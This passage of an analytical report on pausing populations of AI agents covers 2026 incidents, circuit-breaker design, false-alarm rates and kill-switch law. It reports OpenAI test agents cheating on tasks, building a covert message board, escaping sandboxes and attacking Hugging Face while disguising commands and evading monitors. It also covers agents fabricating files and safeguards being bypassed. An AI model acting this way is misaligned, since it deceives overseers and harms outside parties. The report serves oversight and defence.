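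The alternative is a shared budget. Before each purchase, the system deducts an allowance for the possible loss, and it refuses any purchase that would overdraw the budget. The company loses 25% of a purchase's value on average, but the system deducts 52%, a loss that only one purchase in twenty exceeds. Actual losses therefore end at about 48% of the limit (25 ÷ 52), and they stayed within the limit in every run. However, the system refuses 86% of the purchases in the rush, including many that made sense on their own.

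Like an aggregate trigger, the budget is a preset limit on a total, but it counts actions before they happen, so a delay in observing losses does not matter. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked similarly if the firm had connected it to something that could block orders.

But the budget needs a good estimate of the loss each action might cause. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler find that losses can still exceed the limit if the system misclassifies actions or if a shared cause makes many of them go wrong together. A circuit breaker doesn't need these estimates, so it can respond to a surge in behaviour that nobody thought dangerous. Any budget that classed a wiki edit as harmless would have allowed the agents to leave test answers on German wikis, but a circuit breaker that counted edits to outside sites might have caught the surge.

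## AI agents that were stopped in 2026

None of the best-documented stops of AI systems in 2026 is known to have come from an automatic limit on a total, such as the number of messages between agents. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face locked them out, and OpenAI shut them down about a week later. The agents would probably have exceeded a sensible limit on messages about two days before the break-in, but OpenAI had halted and restarted the same kind of test only days earlier, and the behaviour had come back. In September, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI, and a training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm.

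### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox on a test called ExploitGym, in which it had to turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible, since OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. The company meant the agents to have no open internet access and no contact with one another, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server.

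On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders on that server that other agents could see. It wrote a request for help as a folder name, and others replied the same way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

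The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them found a way to get private data out of a Hugging Face server. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

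METR had unusually good access, but OpenAI chose the dates it could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR also had too much material to read, so it left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR's message counts, which come from the server's files, are more reliable than its account of why agents acted as they did.

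### A halt and a restart before the attack

Similar behaviour had begun in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. On 27 June OpenAI's security software raised an alarm because agents were scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

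Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the server fail. The failure was an unplanned circuit breaker of the kind the Brady report describes. During the repair, staff found that agents had gained administrator powers over the server. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a clean copy, removed the login all the agents shared and blocked the flaw they had used. Tests resumed on 7 July.

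Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new server came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and clearing the server had deleted the agents' old messages. But the model behind most of the agents had been in training while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that this training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. The restarted agents were therefore still inclined to look for other weaknesses.

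OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An automatic trigger could have overridden the 27 June decision to let the run continue, but it would not have prevented the mistake of restarting too soon on 7 July.

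### How long the attack and the response took

The table combines OpenAI's times with METR's, some of which METR had to reconstruct. All are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event | Hours since the first message on the main board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message | 0 |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages | 6 |
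| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code on an outside system, rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal | 9.5 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first reveals private data | 54 |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons | 74.5 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | Over 97 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security software raises an alarm | 253 |
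| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the tests | 259 |

Hugging Face ended the attack without knowing whose agents were carrying it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The company's later timeline starts on 9 July with the agents' preparations. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), it gives a total of roughly 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on 11 July.

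OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alarm on 19 July was about OpenAI's own systems, which agents were by then attacking too. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face therefore lasted about two days. OpenAI took about nine days from the first leak of data to connect the break-in to its own agents. In terms of the reaction-delay model, the harm to Hugging Face was complete before OpenAI's stop began, but the stop did end the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

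OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family after finding that version still handling a little traffic.

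#### The agents that stopped on 12 July

The nearest thing to a population-wide stop during the attack came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know the cause but thinks an outside process probably killed them, and nothing in either report suggests that a safety rule triggered this.

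The attack slowed but did not end. Hugging Face counted 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half the number of the day before, and 1,130 on 13 July. The agents had learned little about the scoring from the attack, which may also explain part of the decline. The remaining agents could still read what the others had posted, and on 13 July they copied private source code from Hugging Face. If a pause misses some agents, they can still use everything the stopped agents have shared.

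### Would a count of messages have stopped it in time?

OpenAI intended these agents to be isolated, so the normal number of messages between them was zero and a message limit could have been very low. The agents would have hit even a limit of 1,000 messages within three hours, about 50 hours before data first leaked from Hugging Face.

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours after the alarm to make the first shutdowns. With the same delay, a limit of 1,000 messages would have stopped the tests at about 7:30 a.m. on 9 July, an hour before agents first ran code on the outside system. A limit of 1,900 would have stopped the tests after that code ran, but still about 42 hours before the Hugging Face incident.

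However, nobody was counting the messages, which were folder names in a store that held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. To count them, an operator would first have had to realise that agents could communicate through folder names.

A cruder measure, the number of entries, might have worked. METR and an OpenAI researcher looked at a sample of the 18.8 million entries that were not messages. More than 90% seemed to come from agents cheating on their tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the server. If the sample is representative, ordinary use produced fewer than a million entries, so a limit of a few times that number would have been exceeded, and no one would have needed to know what the entries meant. The published figures do not show whether this would have happened before or after the break-in.

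The limits in these examples were also chosen with hindsight. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and a burst of new entries on the server could have a harmless cause, such as many agents installing the same software. Nobody has published how often such a limit would trip on an ordinary day.

#### Alternatives to pausing everyone

Reading individual agents' reasoning might also have caught the behaviour, because agents wrote openly about their excitement at finding one another. OpenAI says that the automated monitoring of each agent's reasoning and actions it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Even so, the incident is weak evidence that only a total across agents can reveal collective behaviour, though it is better evidence that a total can reveal it early.

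Stopping only the busiest agent would probably not have been enough. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 20% of the assignments on the board on 9 July. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5%, because other coordinators had become active. A population-wide pause would have stopped all the coordinators, but most of the agents it paused would never have used the board.

#### Falsified records and handovers

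An operator that counts agents' actions also needs records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had at some point disguised one command as another, though the cases it found were small tests. Disguising commands this way would leave a count of all commands correct but could distort a count of one dangerous kind. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two describe different runs or different logs.

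The agents also worked around interruptions. Their sandboxes occasionally restarted and erased their recent memory, so they built a system that reported the restarts on the message board. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Some agents sought out others that had almost used up their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group information.

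No agent is known to have hurried to finish before a pause, so this is not a magnet effect. But an agent that expected a pause could leave its work on a message board and collect it afterwards. Agents with little time left were also more willing to take risks for the group, which is a reason not to announce a pause to them in advance.

### OpenAI's new rule and the September pause

On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. In its August report, OpenAI set time limits for responding to worrying behaviour. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting it, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

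Most of the new alarms respond to what particular agents do, such as crossing a security boundary or communicating without permission. OpenAI has also started monitoring an aggregate measure, the volume of network traffic, but describes this as a means of detection, not a trigger for an automatic stop. The company was still working on software that would end a test if nobody answered an alarm.

An incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a model in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot to help identify a person mentioned in a blog. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended about two and a half hours after that. If the August rule applied to this alarm, the stop came about two hours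 late.

Detection was far faster than in July, so nearly all the delay came after someone was already looking. OpenAI found that an automatic stop had not worked as expected, which confused staff. People who expect a system to stop itself may be slower to intervene.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models, along with its internal use of them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to the agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that behaviour. But Exame reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it would have begun around 20 September, before the disclosure. The escape through the filter is therefore the likelier cause, and *OpenAI resumes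 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) also gives it as the reason.

OpenAI had said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it prepared for this restart more thoroughly than for the one in July. In July it had mainly closed the routes that agents were known to have used. This time it searched for routes they might use next by having teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, with program code and hints to help them, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed without internet access, using stored copies of web pages.

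OpenAI still decided for itself that the system was safe to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps, and Condon reports that the company expects to pause again.

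### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June stop began at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to end access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how AI systems are halted, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

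Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, a much wider stop than the order required. An operator who cannot tell which AI agents a fault affects would also have to pause all of them.

The government acted on a single finding, that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that other public models could find the same flaws and that the same standard, applied to every company, would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that argument. It later tested older and weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit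 code.

The models came back in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) confirms. Most users had been without Fable 5 for nearly 19 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases.

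A trading halt has a published length and a known method of reopening, but when Anthropic withdrew its models, it could not tell customers how long the stop would last or what would end it. Anthropic restored access more carefully than it had withdrawn it, waiting for a specific repair and starting with a small group of users.

#### What stopping costs

Anthropic did not estimate in either of its posts how much the withdrawal harmed its customers. The company described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but its other models stayed available during the withdrawal. Many users therefore lost the difference in quality between Fable 5 and the next best model, and had the trouble of switching without notice. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software would have lost more than someone who used it to draft letters.

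The models returned with a new classifier that blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5's safeguards had been strict from the start, because Anthropic had deliberately set them to refuse many requests that were probably safe.

OpenAI lost 11 days of training on its most advanced models to its September pause. The clearest dollar figure is for the investigation of the July attack, where METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, over six days. That covers the AI analysis but not the investigators' time or OpenAI's own much larger inquiry. If an operator keeps agents paused until it understands what they did, the cost and speed of this kind of analysis will partly determine how long the pause lasts.

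### How often harmful AI is stopped

Perez examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Two language models from different companies independently classified each incident under rules fixed in advance. The models found no stop in about 970 incidents, or roughly 80%.

For cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the models also recorded what was missing. This was mostly the legal or institutional authority to act in cases of harm to information, the economy or society, and mostly the technical means in cases of physical harm and cases involving AI agents.

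The 80% does not mean that four in five dangerous AI systems run unchecked. A stop that works early may prevent the harm and leave no incident to report, so a collection of incidents will tend to omit the most successful stops. Some harms, such as a chatbot giving one person dangerous advice, are over at once and may leave nothing for a stop to interrupt. And if a news report omits that a company switched something off, anyone who classifies the incident from that report may record no stop.

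The two models trained on much of the same text, so they may misread an ambiguous report in the same way. When they do, the second model adds little protection, as with monitors whose errors are correlated. The comparison between kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the overall percentage, if such mistakes are about equally common in each kind.

OpenAI's experience fits the finding about AI agents. The company had the authority to stop its own tests at any time, but in late August it was still building the tools to let staff halt every test of a given type, or every agent of a given kind, across the company.

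## Designing a population-wide pause for AI agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind and at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, have each proposed automatic pauses for populations of AI agents. Neither group gives numerical limits, and few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. A firm could still write a workable rule today. The hardest decisions would be what to count and when to restart the agents, and stock exchanges offer little guidance on either.

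### Two proposals for graded stops

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine agents that buy and sell services in a market partly sealed off from the open internet and the real financial system. When monitors detect a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in transactions, the mildest response is to charge more for each transaction or limit how many requests the fastest agents can make. The strongest is to pause all non-essential activity. In an emergency, the operator could also switch off particular tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

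Under this proposal, when agents are paused, analysts review the anomaly, and full operation resumes only after they have classified it and, if necessary, contained it. A trading halt triggered by a 7% market drop can end after 15 minutes even if nobody knows why prices fell, but agents have no reopening auction, so somebody has to look for the cause.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, describes two circuit breakers for platforms where several organisations run agents. One measures the agents' combined use of a shared resource. If ten firms' agents drew 12 megawatts per firm from a power line that can carry 100, each firm's demand would be reasonable, but the total would overload the line. The platform would first limit how fast agents can draw power and, if that failed, pause them all.

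The other circuit breaker measures how many agents do the same thing at once. If an energy supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents may switch to it together. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all switch to another. The Gradient Institute suggests delaying such transactions, and slowing or pausing the agents if the switching becomes too synchronised.

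For agents inside one firm, it recommends that an order to stop an agent also reach every agent it has created. Agents should expire after a set time in case the order never arrives, and the platform should cap how many can exist. Without these measures, a pause could miss agents that the operator does not know about.

Both proposals rest on argument, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that many of their measures still need development.

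### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop it. Three provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

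Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Once it applies, providers must build these systems so that a human overseer can halt them in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act does not define a safe state. Public authorities may not use the stop function themselves, but they can order a recall, which may include disabling the system. The article applies to each system separately, so it does not require a limit on what thousands of agents do together.

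Korea gives its government more direct power. The head of any central government agency can order a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the order must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company might be unable to carry out an order because it never built one. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated institution, would work in an emergency.

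The United States has no federal law of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model and sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order (*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

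The House bill could allow an order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A threshold based on deaths or damage is met only after the harm has occurred, and an order that requires three officials to consult would come too late for anything that spreads in minutes. The bill's supporters cite the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment, but Tom's Hardware describes the power to issue orders as applying to deployed models, so it might not have covered an internal test.

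Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying a model's development or release, but not stopping a model already in use. Google DeepMind's framework therefore does not require the kind of pause that the company's own researchers have proposed.

### A pause rule for 30,000 agents

A hypothetical firm runs 30,000 agents, in 60 teams of 500, to handle purchasing, customer requests and software. On a normal morning the agents send one another 60,000 messages a minute, 3,000 of them between teams. The table sets out a possible rule for pausing them, using the seven parts of an exchange's halt rule. All the figures are invented.

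| Part | The firm's rule |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Messages that agents try to send to other teams, per minute |
| Reference value | Average for the same time of the week over the last eight weeks, here 3,000 |
| Threshold | 25% above the reference value to slow the agents, and 100% above to pause them |
| Scope | The slowdown limits messages between teams and bans new agents; the pause stops every agent except a short list doing essential work |
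| Authority | Software acts at both limits, and any engineer on duty may pause the agents sooner |
| Duration | At least 15 minutes, and then until two people agree to end it |
| Reopening | In stages, after staff have identified the cause and contained it |

#### What to count

Suppose a harmful exchange between teams starts at 100 messages a minute and doubles every five minutes. It would take about 36 minutes to raise total traffic of 60,000 messages a minute by a quarter, but only about 15 minutes to raise the 3,000 a minute between teams by a quarter, and about 25 to double them. Messages between teams also spread problems from one part of the population to another, so they are better to limit than total messages.

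The rule would still miss a small conspiracy. In the first hours of the Hugging Face incident, agents posted only about five messages a minute. The firm therefore needs separate, much lower limits on actions agents should almost never take, such as trying to reach an unapproved outside address.

The software counts attempted messages, including those the slowdown blocks, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend. But an agent may resend a blocked message many times, and those repeats could push the count to the second limit without any new activity. The firm can avoid this by giving each message a number and counting each number only once.

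The two limits are set far apart, unlike China's in 2016, to give the slowdown time to work. In the example, the second limit is reached ten minutes after the first.

#### How to stop the agents

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Each has a drawback. If a firm cuts off the model, instructions the agent has already issued may still run. If it blocks one tool, the agent may try another. Cutting the power may destroy records investigators need.

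The firm could first block the connections, so that the agents can't send anything new, and then stop the programs. But an agent may be halfway through a change. For example, it may have removed 500 parts from one warehouse's records but not yet added them to another's. The firm could give each agent ten seconds to finish or undo its current change. This is one practical way to interpret "safe state", which the EU law doesn't define.

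#### Who decides

The software acts without asking anyone because people often fail to use a stop that is within reach. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also analyzed AI incidents and found that in 340 of the 972 cases where nobody used a stop, one was available.

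Tomašev and colleagues warn that people or agents who gain control of a central enforcement system could disable it or turn it against others. The firm should therefore require two people's approval to change a limit or end a pause. Because AI systems have occasionally resisted attempts to interrupt them, the pause software should also run where the agents cannot alter it.

#### Restarting in stages

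A staged restart is sensible, but a first stage without problems is weak evidence that restarting all the agents is safe. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) points out that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. If the firm restarts 10% of the agents (3,000), only about 1% of the possible pairs are active.

Suppose that before the pause each harmful event caused 1.5 others, spread evenly across the population. With a tenth of the agents running, each event causes 0.15 others, and the events die out. Once more than 20,000 agents are running, two-thirds of the population, each event causes more than one other, and the number of events can grow again. So the firm has to watch the later stages at least as closely as the early ones.

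Work also piles up during a pause, and if all the agents start on it at once when they restart, the surge could trigger another pause. Chiodo and Müller describe a similar danger on electricity grids, where smart devices that independently choose the same cheap hour could all switch on together. The firm can restart its teams a few minutes apart to spread the load.

### False alarms

Some pauses will happen when nothing is wrong. Suppose the software reads one count every minute, the readings follow a normal distribution, and each is independent of the last. The chance that a reading is more than four standard deviations above the average is about 0.0000317. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a pause at that level would give

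525,600 × 0.0000317 ≈ 17 false alarms a year.

A limit five standard deviations above the average would produce about 0.15 false alarms a year, or one every six or seven years. If the standard deviation of the firm's count is 150 messages, the firm's lower limit is five standard deviations above the average and its upper limit is twenty. Under these assumptions, a false alarm would almost always slow the agents without pausing them.

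Real data have fatter tails than a normal distribution, meaning that extreme readings are more common. Suppose the count's standard deviation triples in 1% of minutes, such as those at the end of a financial quarter. In those minutes, a limit set at five ordinary standard deviations is only 1.67 standard deviations from the mean. About 250 readings a year would exceed it, though many would come close together and belong to the same alarm.

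Monitoring more counts or checking them more often also produces more false alarms. Twenty independent counts, each with a limit at five standard deviations, would give about three false alarms a year. One count with the same limit, read every second, would give about nine. An operator who wants a faster response therefore has to accept more false alarms or set a higher limit.

The time lost to false alarms depends mostly on how long each pause lasts. Seventeen false alarms a year would stop the agents for a little over four hours in total if each pause lasted 15 minutes, but for 68 hours if staff needed four hours to investigate each one. The effect on staff may be worse than the lost time. If a real emergency happens once every two years, 34 of every 35 pauses are false, and staff would probably learn to restart the agents without investigating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*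 describes similar fatigue in people who approve a constant stream of requests.

Before switching the rule on, the firm could run the software in a trial that only records when it would have acted. A short trial gives limited reassurance, because even if the software records no alarms in 90 days, the true alarm rate could be as high as about 12 a year at the usual 95% confidence level.

A limit can easily be set too low. Chiodo and Müller suggest that an automatic shutoff at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, which they estimate traded about $29 million a minute during its accident. But a broker of Knight's size very likely traded more than $1 million a minute on ordinary days, so the limit would have stopped its normal business.

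### Slow growth

A limit can also fail to trip as activity gradually rises to a dangerous level. If messages between teams grew by a steady 1% a day, they would never exceed a limit set 25% above the previous day's level. Yet their number would double in about 70 days and reach nearly 38 times its starting level after a year.

The firm's eight-week average works better. After eight weeks of 1% daily growth, the count is about 35% above the reference value, well past the lower limit. But at 0.2% a day, the count stays only about 6% above the reference value, even though activity doubles in less than a year. Random variation would occasionally push the count over the limit, and staff could easily mistake these crossings for false alarms.

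A fixed baseline detects both kinds of growth. If staff approve 3,000 messages as normal on 1 January, growth of 1% a day takes the count 25% above that level on the 23rd day. An ordinary increase in business would do the same, so the baseline should trigger a review instead of a pause. Someone would have to explain the growth before a higher baseline is approved. If staff approve every increase without asking for an explanation, the baseline will rise along with the message count.

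Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest tracking how fast a population's abilities grow, because dangerous collective abilities may build up gradually without a clear moment when they appear.

Some slow harm goes undetected because nobody is measuring it. Chiodo and Müller give the example of "model collapse", in which AI models trained on other models' output become less varied and less coherent. AI-written text had been building up online for some time before researchers identified the problem in 2024.

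### A count is not a price

A share price combines everyone's buying and selling in one number, and a fall in the price does direct harm by forcing some people to sell. A message count has neither property. It may double because agents are spreading a harmful trick or because customers have sent twice as many orders.

A limit on quantity can also fail to limit value. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, a security review, criticises a circuit breaker for crypto withdrawals because it tracks the number of tokens withdrawn, not their value. A limit of 1,000 tokens an hour allows withdrawals of $10,000 when a token is worth $10, but $100,000 when it is worth $100. A limit on the number of payments by AI agents would have the same fault if the agents switched from small to large payments.

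The operator can watch several quantities, though this causes more false alarms. The Gradient Institute's measure of how many agents do the same thing at once is probably the most useful addition, because it directly tracks the loss of independence that makes crowds dangerous. It would have worked well for the purchasing agents in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, which all bought at the same time after one alert. But it would also trigger a pause when many agents respond sensibly to the same true news.

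Exchanges have a version of this problem, since a 7% fall in stock prices may come from panic or from a real shock such as a pandemic. But they at least know to monitor prices, while an operator of AI agents has to guess which count a future failure will change.

### Agents that learn the limit

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just under any fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions. Agents might also hurry to finish before a pause, as sellers do in the magnet-effect models. Both proposals would keep the triggers secret, and Tomašev and colleagues would also change them over time.

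The Brady task force's reason for telling investors about halts in advance hardly applies inside one firm, because its agents have no savings to protect. Advance notice matters more on a shared platform, where businesses need to know what could interrupt their work. The platform could tell them that a pause is possible and how it would end, without publishing the exact limits that would trigger one.

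Random limits make it harder for agents to stay just below them. Suppose the firm picks its lower limit at random each day, between 3,600 and 4,200 messages a minute. Agents that keep their messages at 3,900 will exceed it on half of all days, so they have a 97% chance of tripping it within five days. The drawback is that false alarms rise from 0.15 to about 0.9 a year, assuming normally distributed readings, because some days' limits are closer to ordinary activity.

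Agents that stay below 3,600 messages a minute do not trigger this rule. They could send nearly 600 extra messages a minute indefinitely, or more than 860,000 a day, and the eight-week average would rise to include them. The fixed baseline is therefore needed to guard against deliberate evasion as well as slow growth.

### What a pause leaves in place

After a pause, agents can resume with the same aim or false belief. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told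 them it didn't exist.

Stopping those agents for an hour would have changed nothing, because the file and their memories would have remained. Staff would have had to delete the file, correct the memories, or mark which files came from a reliable source. Even that may not be enough if training has made the model generally inclined to behave this way, as OpenAI found after it restarted its tests in July. The operator would then have to retrain or replace the model, or remove the tools that make the behaviour dangerous.

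A pause can also do harm by stopping essential work. Some agents may be watching for fraud or helping to balance a power network. Perez notes that California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues deal with this by pausing only non-essential activity.

A cascade can die out even if a few agents are exempt from the pause. Suppose each harmful event had been causing 1.5 others on average, spread evenly across the firm's agents. If the firm exempts 5% of them, each event among the exempt agents causes an average of 0.075 others within that group. The danger is greater if the exempt agents are unusually well connected or already pursuing a harmful plan. The attack on Hugging Face continued after a large share of the agents had stopped.

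Managers also have an incentive to call their own agents essential. The firm should settle its list of essential agents in advance, keep it short, and train people to take over as much of those agents' work as possible. Perez similarly argues for fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

### When nobody controls every agent

A firm can stop its own agents, and the members of a shared platform can agree on a common rule for pausing theirs. But on the open internet, nobody has the authority or the technical means to pause everyone's agents at once.

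Sometimes one participant can end a harmful loop alone. Chiodo and Müller describe two booksellers whose programs set prices for a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first seller's. The higher price rose by almost 27% a day until it passed $23 million. The loop ended when one seller switched off its program.

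Chiodo and Müller conclude that a harmful interaction can end even if only one party has an effective shutoff. That works for two sellers but much less well for a large population. If each harmful event causes an average of 1.5 others, and a firm with 5% of the agents pauses them, each event among the remaining agents still causes about 1.43 others, so the number of harmful events keeps growing.

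Crypto markets face a similar problem because many of their exchanges are programs that no company operates. Vander Vos's *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi* proposes building the halt into the token itself. Each transfer of a token is recorded by a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared ledger called a blockchain. If the price fell too far, the contract would block all transfers for five minutes, on every exchange. For a token that exists on several blockchains, the contract that triggered the halt would send a stop signal to the token's contracts on the other blockchains.

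The contract could check the price before every transfer, but transfers would be slower and more expensive. An outside service could watch the price instead, but an attacker might compromise it. Periodic checks are cheaper but can miss a crash that happens between them, and attackers may keep their activity below the level that triggers a check. Operators of AI agents face a similar choice between checking every action and checking only a sample.

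Vander Vos, who works at the crypto company Circle, reports no test of the design. He also overstates its reach by calling it impossible to bypass. Some large exchanges hold their customers' tokens and record trades in their own books, so people could keep trading there without a blockchain transfer. A freeze would also stop borrowers from sending tokens to secure their loans, which could cause some of the forced sales it is meant to prevent.

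*ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) describes such circuit breakers as still rare in crypto markets. It contrasts MakerDAO's emergency shutdown, which stops the entire crypto lending system, with its own design for exchanging tokens between blockchains. That design tightens withdrawal limits and other trading terms when messages from another blockchain arrive late. In the paper's replay of 547 days of data, it reduced the worst-case shortfall by 73%. Operators of AI agents could similarly slow the population whenever activity reports arrive late, without waiting for those reports to show a problem.

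The EU's Data Act already calls for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to interrupt or stop them, as *A Regulatory Compliance Protocol for Asset Interoperability Between Traditional and Decentralized Finance* (2026) explains.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a stop inside the token would be a stop in something many agents need wherever they run, such as a model or a payment network. A model provider could cut off every agent that uses its model, though some agents' programs could switch to a competitor's model. A payment network could hold all payments from agents. This would be harder to get around, but agents could still delete files or publish private data.
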